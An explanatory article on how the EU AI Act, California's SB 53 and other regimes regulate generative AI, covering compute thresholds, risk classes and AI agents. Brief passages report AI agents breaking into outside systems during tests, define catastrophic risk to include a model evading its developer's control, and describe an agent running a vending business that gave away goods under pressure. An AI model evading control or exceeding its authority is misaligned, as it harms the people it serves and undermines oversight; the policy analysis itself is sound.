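# Can current AI regulation keep generative AI safe? The EU and other regimes as models change

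## The laws in force and the problem of keeping pace

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio, video or computer code in response to a request. Its best-known products are chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Companies also increasingly run the technology as AI agents, which use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human supervision. China introduced rules for public generative AI services in 2023. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024, and California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws for the companies that train the largest models. In much of the world, though, chatbots fall under older consumer protection, privacy and liability laws.

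A legislature usually needs years to pass a law, while developers release new models every few months, and those models can do things nobody anticipated when drafting began. All of these rules face this problem, and whether they can keep generative AI safe depends a good deal on how they address it.

### Models, systems, providers and deployers

A generative model is stored as a very large file of numbers. Its developer sets the numbers by training, a process that adjusts them over huge amounts of data until the model can continue a text or create an image convincingly. According to *Recital 97* of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model needs further components, such as a user interface, to become an AI system. For example, ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models.

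The EU regulates both layers. It uses the term general-purpose AI (GPAI) model for a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. *Recital 99* of the Act gives large generative models as the typical example. The Act classes some GPAI models as systemic-risk models, meaning that they could cause large-scale harm, and sets extra duties for them.

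Two roles matter most in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses an AI system in a professional capacity. If a start-up builds a note-taking assistant for doctors on an OpenAI model and a hospital adopts it, OpenAI is the provider of the model, the start-up is the provider of the system, and the hospital is the deployer. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. Most of a provider's duties start when it first makes the model or system available in the EU, which the Act calls "placing on the market".

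American state laws use a simpler scheme. They apply to frontier developers, meaning companies that train models using more than a set amount of compute, and mostly do not cover businesses that build on those models.

### Three kinds of harm

Some of the harm comes from the content itself, such as a deepfake of a politician or a sexual image of a real person made without consent, and lawmakers can address it by regulating the output. In the EU, deepfakes must carry labels and AI-made content must carry machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, the EU's 2026 amendment of the Act, added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual intimate material. In the US, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it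 a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made images.

Harm to individual users is harder to trace to any one output. Over weeks of conversation, a chatbot can deceive a lonely or unwell person or foster dependence, even if no single message is unlawful. The EU requires chatbots to tell users they are dealing with a machine, and it bans systems that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways.

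Large-scale harm covers cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control over the AI itself. California's definition is unusually exact. In AGORA's copy of the statute, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

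- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- the model acts without meaningful human oversight and carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- the model evades the control of its developer or user.

The EU drew its boundary much more loosely. Under the AI Act, as the European Commission sets out the definition, systemic risk can come from a model's reach in the EU market or from the damage it could do to people's health, security or rights, or to society at large. The definition sets no threshold for deaths or dollars. The Commission's list of such risks includes harmful manipulation, so the same conduct can count in the EU both as harm to a user and as harm at scale. California's wording is easier for a company to apply, but it excludes many thousands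 of small injuries that never add up to a "single incident".

Evidence appears sooner for some of these harms than for others. A regulator can collect examples of abusive images within days of a model's release. But there may be no examples of a catastrophe until the first one happens, so rules to prevent it have to rely on tests, forecasts and near misses.

### Which laws apply, and from when

The table shows the position in early December 2026.

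| Regime | Legal status | Start |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Regulation, directly binding on companies | In force August 2024; GPAI duties from 2 August 2025, enforceable from 2 August 2026; high-risk systems from 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
| California SB 53 | State statute | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State statute | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | State statute | 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
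| US federal law | No general AI statute; narrow laws and executive orders | TAKE IT DOWN Act signed 19 May 2025 |
| China | Binding administrative measures for public generative AI services | 15 August 2023 |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Statute | 22 January 2026 |
| Japan AI Promotion Act | Statute without fines | Fully in force 1 September 2025 |
| United Kingdom | No general AI statute; existing regulators apply existing law | No start date |

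The EU made its AI Act a regulation, the strongest legal form available to it. As Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, a regulation takes effect without national legislation and binds private companies as well as governments. The UNESCO and OECD recommendations on AI commit governments politically but are not legally binding. However, the Act's duties take effect in stages. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* shows that those for high-risk systems, such as systems used in hiring, will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

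Of the three American state laws, only California's is already in effect. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a disclosure, reporting and transparency law. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, with amendments aligning some key definitions with California's, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois went further in July by requiring a yearly independent audit.

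Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three statutes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them a de facto national standard, while Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an emerging patchwork. The first description seems more accurate for this small group of developers, because the statutes overlap heavily and a company that sells one model nationwide has little reason to run a separate safety programme for each state.

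The United States had no comprehensive federal law governing the development or use of AI in June 2026, according to Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and that was still true in late November. The main federal attempts to override state AI laws have been an executive order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, none of which is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). On 29 September, AI executives signed a voluntary accord on model safety with President Trump. That same month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two binding safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

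Japan and the UK have taken the lightest approach. Japan's act sets up a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and asks businesses to cooperate with government policy. Officials may investigate harmful uses and issue guidance, but the act gives them no power to fine. In the UK, a 2023 government white paper set out five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, for existing regulators to apply in their own fields. The UK's AI Security Institute tests advanced models by agreement with their developers, and no AI statute requires developers to submit them.

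### Why law falls behind

Writers on technology policy call the gap between law and technology the pacing problem. A statute stays fixed until the legislature passes another, while technology changes more or less continuously, so a law that fitted when it passed fits a little worse each month. *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (Technology Liberation Front, 2018) describes the problem as a force that is making governments rethink how they regulate many sectors.

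The AI Act shows how far law can lag behind AI. The Commission proposed it in April 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT nineteen months later, while the bill was still under negotiation. The Act entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose AI began a year later, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce them until August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

After a statute passes, companies still need guidance on what it requires, and in the EU some of that guidance was also late. The Code of Practice, which GPAI providers can use to show that they comply, was due on 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, just over three weeks before the duties began. Guidance on reporting serious incidents was due in August 2025, and the Commission had still not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum updated its timeline in 2026. The Digital Omnibus,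 which the same organisation describes as swift, took about nine months.

The British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980 why legislating sooner is not a cure. When a technology is new, a government can still change its course easily, but nobody yet knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is plain, companies and customers have built the technology into their work, and it is hard to change. This is the Collingridge dilemma. It differs from the pacing problem because a faster legislature would narrow the pacing gap but would act on even less information.

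For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European specialists over two rounds in mid-2024. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving regulatory gaps. Some said that people already saw the AI Act as rushed and premature, although it had taken years to draft. Others warned that waiting for wide adoption might let the market settle into an unsafe state that is harder to undo. One respondent disagreed that regulation needs to keep pace with technology, arguing that it states the values to which new technology must conform.

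That objection is partly right about general prohibitions, since a ban on manipulating vulnerable people still applies when a new model comes out. The objection is much weaker for rules that depend on technical detail, such as which tests a developer must run or how much compute makes a model dangerous.

### Writing rules that last

Legislators usually try to keep pace through technology-neutral drafting, which regulates what a technology does and what effects it has without naming the technique. The AI Act, for example, defines an AI system as a machine-based system that operates with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition does not mention chatbots or any particular kind of neural network. When AI agents became common, the European Commission could therefore say in its published answers that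 the Act has no separate category for them and that its existing definitions of systems and GPAI models cover them.

But a definition can cover a new product even when the duties that come with it suit the product poorly. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI by intended use, which worked badly for general-purpose models, so legislators had to add separate rules for them before the Act passed. Neutral wording is also vague. One surveyed expert called the Act's definitions "too broad and ambiguous", while others saw the same breadth as flexibility.

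Taken to its logical conclusion, the case for neutrality is a case against having any AI laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), an article in a Harvard law journal, argues that the response to new technology is a larger danger than the technology itself, because governments acting in haste may give up the durability and generality of older law. Frank Easterbrook, an American judge, made a similar point about the internet in 1996, when he argued that nobody needs a "law of the horse" because the ordinary law of sales and injuries already covers horses. *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025), however, argues that general principles are not enough for AI because it is too opaque, too autonomous and too capable of systemic harm.

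How well older law works depends on the kind of harm. Someone injured by a chatbot can sue under it, and a court can work out the details afterwards. This works poorly for a cyberattack on a power grid, because the aim is to prevent the first attack, and general tort principles don't specify which tests a developer should run beforehand.

The surveyed experts put less weight on drafting than the EU's own legislative guidance does. In the second round, Ojanen and colleagues asked 18 of them what matters most in keeping the AI Act future-proof. Enough resources for enforcement scored 80 out of 90, updating the Act through secondary legislation scored 71, and technology-neutral definitions scored 65. The panel was small, included almost nobody from industry, and answered before any of the Act's duties applied, so the ranking deserves only modest weight. But it fits the EU's experience since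 then, in which late guidance and late enforcement powers have caused more visible trouble than the definition of an AI system.

### Five tests of resilience

A resilient rule keeps covering, guiding and correcting developers after the technology changes. Good wording achieves only part of this. Five tests assess the parts separately, and a law can pass some and fail others.

1. *Does the rule still cover the new model?* The AI Act's definitions passed this test when agents arrived. A rule that identifies dangerous models by a fixed amount of training compute could fail it if developers find ways to build equally capable models with less.

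2. *Do its duties still reduce risk?* A chatbot's notice that it is a machine protects a user who might have taken it for a person. It does little for someone who knows perfectly well and depends on it anyway. SB 53 raises a harder version of the problem, because it requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that they write themselves. The protection can be no better than what the developer puts in.

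3. *Does the regulator learn of failures?* California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Reporting duties help only where the legal definition of an incident matches the way new systems actually go wrong.

4. *Can it act in time?* This takes legal powers, skilled staff and a procedure quicker than the harm. The AI Office gained its power to fine GPAI providers on 2 August 2026, weeks after AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests.

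5. *Can lawmakers revise the rule?* From January 2027 a California agency must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It can only recommend, and the legislature has to pass any change. The EU can alter some parts of its Act through secondary legislation and needs a full amendment for others. Ease of revision cuts both ways, since a government can use the same procedure to close a gap or to postpone a duty, and the Digital Omnibus did both.

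## Training compute as the test of which models are dangerous

A law that sets extra duties for dangerous models has to identify them, preferably before they harm anyone. The EU, California, New York, Illinois and South Korea all start with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. They rely on a pattern that has held for years: models trained with more compute predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable in general.

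The EU's main threshold is 10^25, a one followed by 25 zeros, and the American states' threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, which is tenfold in about a year and a half. A threshold that covers only the largest models when legislators agree on it may therefore cover fairly ordinary ones by the time the law applies.

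### Estimating a model's compute

For a standard language model, a developer can estimate training compute with one line of arithmetic:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up the model, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it.

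- A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.
- A model with 405 billion parameters, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, needs about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

The first model's training compute is below the EU threshold of 10^25. The second's is almost four times that threshold but well below the American one of 10^26. If each model kept its current number of parameters, the first would reach the EU threshold at about 24 trillion training tokens, and the second would reach the American threshold at about 41 trillion.

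The number of parameters is a poor guide to training compute by itself. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train. Another example, a model with 600 million parameters, took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP because its developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

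The formula suits "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. A developer can also estimate compute from its hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the running time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. The European Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 would therefore be acceptable even if the provider had really used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

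### The EU's lower line

The first of the AI Act's two classes is the GPAI model. The Act requires that such a model "displays significant generality" but gives no figure for this. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model will normally count as a GPAI model if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or turn text into images or video.

The figure is roughly the compute developers use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. Recital 98 of the Act mentions a billion parameters as a sign of generality. The Commission raised the threshold after a public consultation because several of its original examples were research models from universities and non-profits, which it did not think the Act should cover.

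The test has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is not a GPAI model, although it produces text and is well over the compute threshold. A model below the threshold can still be a GPAI model if it is unusually versatile. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

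### Article 51, step by step

The second class is the systemic-risk model. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a GPAI model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model also qualifies if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The 10^25 threshold is a shortcut for the first route. The law presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has high-impact capabilities, unless the provider proves otherwise. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

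Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or of learning that the model will meet it. Developers reserve chips long before they use them, so under the guidelines they should estimate training compute before the main training run begins. The notice must give the compute figure to two significant digits and explain how the provider reached it.

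The provider can use the same notice to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It might submit actual or forecast benchmark results showing that the model will perform worse than the leading ones. The European Commission says providers cannot use safeguards as an argument, because a model that needs them still poses the risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties end on the day it informs the provider. The provider must then notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

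Designation, the second route, is for models that the presumption misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, and it must consider the seven criteria in Annex XIII. The first three, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* sets them out, are parameters, training data and compute. The other four, listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu, are much broader:

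- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as a named example;
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use;
- reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed, but it must give new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it current, while protecting trade secrets.

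The compute threshold is a fixed number, but the definition it is attached to changes as models improve. The European Commission says that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level, and it compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. So a model released in 2028 with the abilities of the best model of 2026 might fall outside the class, even if those abilities include serious help with a cyberattack. This could be justified, but only where society has built defences in the meantime. Erben and colleagues list such adaptation as a reason to raise thresholds.

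### Compute and revenue in the American states

California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. In AGORA's copy of the statute, the count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. It covers both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by switching from one to the other. The law applies to anyone who has started training a model and intends to use that much compute.

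A company that uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model is a frontier developer. The heavier duties, including the safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) lists the same two thresholds for New York and Illinois.

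| Class | Training compute | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GPAI model | Above 10^23 (Commission guidance) | Generates language, or images or video from text |
| EU: systemic-risk model | Above 10^25 (presumption) | None, but the provider can rebut and the Commission can designate |
| California, New York, Illinois: frontier developer | Above 10^26 | None |
| California, New York, Illinois: large frontier developer | Above 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year |

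The bill New York's legislature passed in 2025 applied to models that exceeded 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million in compute. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, it also covered models made by distillation, which means training a new model to imitate a stronger one, if that cost more than $5 million. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains that the final law instead follows California's definition of a covered model. That definition has no distillation clause.

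South Korea's AI Basic Act also ties safety duties to training compute. The statute leaves the threshold to a presidential decree, which set it at 10^26 floating-point operations.

A revenue test protects small companies from paperwork they cannot afford, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A laboratory with billions from investors and hardly any customers could train the most capable model in the world without needing a safety framework under any of the three state laws. California's legislators recognized part of this problem in the findings at the start of SB 53, where they acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The EU's presumption has no revenue test.

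### How many models are above the lines

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that "only a handful" of models have exceeded the American threshold of 10^26 so far, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The law firm does not name the analysts behind them, so the projections are best read as a rough indication of growth.

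The EU's threshold necessarily covers more models. Erben and colleagues thought in 2025 that it already covered too many, including models of an earlier generation that probably posed no systemic risk. They recommended raising it to 10^26 and using compute to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, a number that a regulator could examine properly. If the projections are roughly right, though, 10^26 will cover more than 20 models by 2027. Erben and colleagues also suggested reviewing the threshold twice a year, or tying it to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. The EU kept the threshold at 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 2026.

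### Where compute misleads

The oldest difficulty with a compute threshold is that developers keep finding better data, architectures and training methods, so the compute needed for a given level of ability falls. A regulator who wants to keep catching models of that ability would have to lower the threshold over time, whereas Erben and colleagues recommend raising it. A rising threshold gives the regulator an early look at the newest models, while a falling one keeps track of a particular danger as the compute needed to produce it falls, but covers many more models. Recital 111, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, says the "initial" threshold should be adjusted for efficiency gains and supplemented with benchmarks, but does not say which of these aims should take priority.

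Distillation is a more awkward case because the gap is partly in the counting rules. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a large model, then trains a small one on its answers. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the small model's total includes the compute used to generate those answers, unless they are publicly accessible, but not the 5 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the large model. The small model can therefore gain much of the large one's ability and still stay under the 10^25 threshold. The exclusion has a sensible reason: counting the large model's training in full would push every model distilled from one this large over the threshold, including weak ones that run on a phone. But it also makes the total the least reliable measure of ability when a developer has copied that ability from another model.

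Both the EU and California count the compute used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes, but a modest amount of it can greatly improve a particular skill. Erben and colleagues report that compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single one. They estimate that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model after the initial training. A model just below the threshold could therefore be ordinary at most things and excellent at finding software flaws. When another company does the extra training, it usually does not become the model's provider, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the minimum for that at a third of the original compute.

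The training compute count leaves out the computation a model uses to answer, because Recital 111 includes only activities meant to improve a model before deployment. OpenAI's o1 was an early example of a model that improves its answers by reasoning at length before it replies. A developer can let such a model work for an hour instead of a minute, or run many copies of it on one problem, without changing its training compute. This seems to me the most serious of the four weaknesses for rules about AI agents, since what an agent achieves depends heavily on how long it runs and which tools it has. Annex XIII does mention autonomy and tools, but they matter only once the Commission takes up a particular model.

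### A biology model outside the rules

ESM3 is a model for designing proteins. It can fill in whichever parts of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure and biological function the user leaves blank. Its developer, EvolutionaryScale, made it in three sizes, with 1.4 billion, 7 billion and 98 billion parameters. Anyone can download an open version of the smallest. The larger two are available only through the company's service, which applies safety filters to requests.

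Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compared ESM3's abilities with a seven-step account of how someone might carry out a biological attack, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judged that the model could make four of the steps easier. This is fairly weak evidence of danger, because the ratings are the researchers' own judgements, based on the model's documentation rather than experiments. According to other work they cite, today's biological tools are unlikely to add to real-world risk. But the legal question does not depend on whether the researchers are right, because the systemic-risk duties exist to make a provider investigate such a possibility.

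Under the current guidelines, EvolutionaryScale probably has no such duty. Only a GPAI model can be a systemic-risk model, and the Commission's test for GPAI covers models that generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also give models of "physical systems" as an example of what the Act leaves out. Yet Annex XIII lists biological sequences as a factor in designating systemic-risk models, and Recital 110 includes help with weapons development among the risks. The Act seems to treat biology as relevant to systemic risk, but the Commission's test excludes most biology models before that risk is assessed.

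Qureshi and colleagues overstate the compute used to train the smallest version. They give 1.07 × 10^24 FLOP and conclude that it exceeds the 10^23 threshold by a factor of ten. But by the formula above, 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite give only 6.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The larger number almost certainly belongs to the 98-billion-parameter version. If so, the downloadable model would have needed about fifteen passes through its data to reach even the lower EU threshold.

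The correction strengthens their main conclusion but weakens one of their remedies. They suggest the Commission could drop the language requirement from its guidelines. That would bring in the largest ESM3, which is already behind a safety filter, but probably leave out the small one that anyone can run. To cover the small model, the Commission would have to use its exception for versatile models below the compute threshold and then designate the model under Annex XIII. The researchers regard designation as the easiest short-term fix. They also propose amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a dangerous model whether or not it counts as general-purpose, which would take longer but would solve the problem.

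### Is compute good enough as a first filter?

Supporters of compute thresholds know about most of these problems. The European Commission calls compute "an imperfect proxy". They argue that the alternatives are worse early in development, when there is no model to test yet. Erben and colleagues argue that a developer can estimate compute before training, that outsiders can check it from hardware records without seeing trade secrets, and that reducing it limits what a model can do. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold does not cover small companies.

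The first advantage, early notice, is real. Erben and colleagues think a developer will usually know one to three weeks before the main training run that its model will exceed the compute threshold. No benchmark can give a regulator that much notice, although the regulator can assess very little before the model is trained.

Outside checks are much less reliable. The same study found no standard method of measuring compute across different kinds of model, and it expressed doubt that regulators could verify reports thoroughly without new legal powers or international agreements. For example, cloud companies hold useful records, but the AI Act does not clearly entitle the Commission to see them. The claim that compute is hard to game holds for developers training a frontier model from scratch, who have no cheap substitute for it, but not for distillation. The study also warns that each new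 counting rule rewards developers for designing models that comply only on paper.

The remaining argument is that mistakes in a first filter are acceptable because something else will catch them. I think this is right, and it is why the EU's version is better than the American one. A provider in the EU can argue that its model should be left out of the class, and the Commission can add a model trained with less than 10^25 operations if it is distilled or has unusual skills. ESM3 shows that this second filter has a gap, but the Commission could largely close it by rewriting its own guidance. SB 53 has no second filter. If a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations turned out to be exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, no California official could designate it as a frontier model, and the law would only encourage its developer to report a critical safety incident.

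## Risk classes based on use, and why chatbots and agents fit them poorly

Compute thresholds apply to models, but the AI Act regulates the products built on those models according to their intended use. A system that sorts job applications falls under strict rules however small its model is, while one that suggests recipes falls under almost none, even if it runs on the most powerful model. This approach suits software with a single use, but a chatbot or AI agent can do thousands of jobs, and the user chooses one after the product is on sale.

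### The four classes

- **Prohibited.** The Act bans a short list of practices outright, including harmful manipulation, the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities and some kinds of social scoring.
- **High-risk.** Systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, are legal, but their providers must meet a long list of requirements.
- **Subject to transparency duties.** Providers and deployers of chatbots, deepfake tools and some other systems must tell people what they are dealing with.
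- **Everything else.** Most software falls here, and the Act asks little more of the companies involved than to support their staff's understanding of AI.

A system can belong to more than one class. A chatbot that interviews job applicants, for example, is high-risk and must also identify itself as a machine.

### How intended purpose decides the class

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk under Article 6. The first covers AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the product needs a third-party safety assessment. The second covers uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which fall into eight areas, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education and vocational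 training, essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. A provider can claim an exception for a listed system that poses no significant risk, but it must document its reasoning before the system goes on sale.

Both routes depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documentation. Any use outside that description is misuse, even if it was predictable. The provider therefore has considerable control over how its system is classified. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes it as unsettled whether a company can avoid the high-risk class just by describing its agent as something else, or whether the authorities may look at how customers actually use it.

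The European Commission's draft guidelines partly address this. If a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. A line in the terms of service excluding such uses is not enough if the advertising shows the product screening CVs. Keeping a person involved in the decision doesn't help either, because it doesn't change what the system is for. The draft also treats several linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a provider can't avoid this classification by splitting the work into steps that look harmless.

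This reading of the Act is sensible, but it is risky for a company to base its plans on it. The guidelines do not bind courts, and the consultation on the draft ran until 23 June 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

### What a high-risk provider must do

Article 8 requires the provider to meet all of the following, taking account of the state of the art:

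- **Article 9:** manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse.
- **Article 10:** check the training and test data for quality and possible bias.
- **Article 11:** write technical documentation that shows how the system complies.
- **Article 12:** make the system keep automatic logs.
- **Article 13:** give deployers usable instructions, including the system's accuracy and known limitations.
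- **Article 14:** design the system so that people can monitor it, override it and stop it.
- **Article 15:** reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and keep them there.

In most cases the provider assesses its own compliance. A deployer has lighter duties, such as following the provider's instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs.

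### An agent ranks 200 applicants

Suppose a small company receives 200 applications for a job, and a manager uploads them to a general-purpose agent and tells it to rank the applicants. A second company sells the agent, and a third developed the model it runs on. Annex III covers systems for evaluating job applicants, so this is a high-risk use. The postponed rules for Annex III systems start to apply on 2 December 2027, and from then someone may have to meet all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15.

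Who that is depends largely on what the agent company has written about its product. The table combines the draft guidelines with the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page.

| The agent company's materials | Provider of the high-risk system | What the agent company owes |
|---|---|---|
| Present the agent as useful for any office task, without consistent limits | The agent company | All the provider's duties |
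| Describe a narrower purpose, such as summarising documents, and do not rule out high-risk uses | Probably the employer | Technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing |
| Clearly rule out high-risk uses throughout | Probably the employer | No duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) |

If the agent company set no limits, the agent was high-risk from the day it went on sale, and the employer is only a deployer. Otherwise, Article 25(1)(c) applies, and a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose becomes its provider.

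The Digital Omnibus spelled out the help that the original provider then owes, but kept an exemption for a provider that has "clearly specified" that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The wording that makes the employer responsible for the system also frees the agent company from having to explain how it works, so an employer with no AI engineers would have to document a product it can't inspect.

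Article 25(4) may soften this a little. It requires a high-risk provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will receive. It has no exemption for suppliers that forbade the high-risk use. But a supplier that has told its customers not to use its agent for hiring has little reason to negotiate with a customer that does so anyway.

It is also unclear whether typing one instruction counts as changing a system's intended purpose. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. If the instruction doesn't count, the employer has merely misused an ordinary product, and the agent has no high-risk provider.

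No party knows everything about how the system was built and used. The model's developer knows how it trained and tested the model, but probably not that anyone is using it for this purpose. The agent company knows which tools and safeguards it added, and only the employer knows what the job requires and what happened to the applicants. The applicants know the least, because although a deployer of a high-risk system must tell them about it, an employer that doesn't realise its system is high-risk won't.

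The model's developer has duties however the agent is classified. It must give companies that build on its model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do, and it must publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also assess and reduce large-scale risks. The Code of Practice lists four that every such developer must examine: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Unfair ranking of job applicants is not on the list, so a developer could follow the Code closely without testing whether its model marks down women's CVs.

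### Three assumptions that agents break

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that difficulties like these come from the Act's basic design. The Act is built for systems that have clear limits when they go on sale and fairly stable risks afterwards, with responsibility divided among people and companies in distinct roles. But an agent's abilities depend on the tools and permissions that a customer gives it later, and its risks change with each new task. Several companies can also contribute to a single action. Some of them make only the tools that the agent uses, and the Act does not count them as providers of either models or systems. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, similarly says that AI supply chains in general are often more complex and changeable than the Act's roles allow for.

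Their opening example is an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers and managed the stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pressed for them. It also offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic later improved the set-up and got much better results in its own offices. But at the *Wall Street Journal*, the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. Testing the agent in one office was evidently a poor guide to how it would behave in another, which is a problem for a law that relies heavily on assessment before sale.

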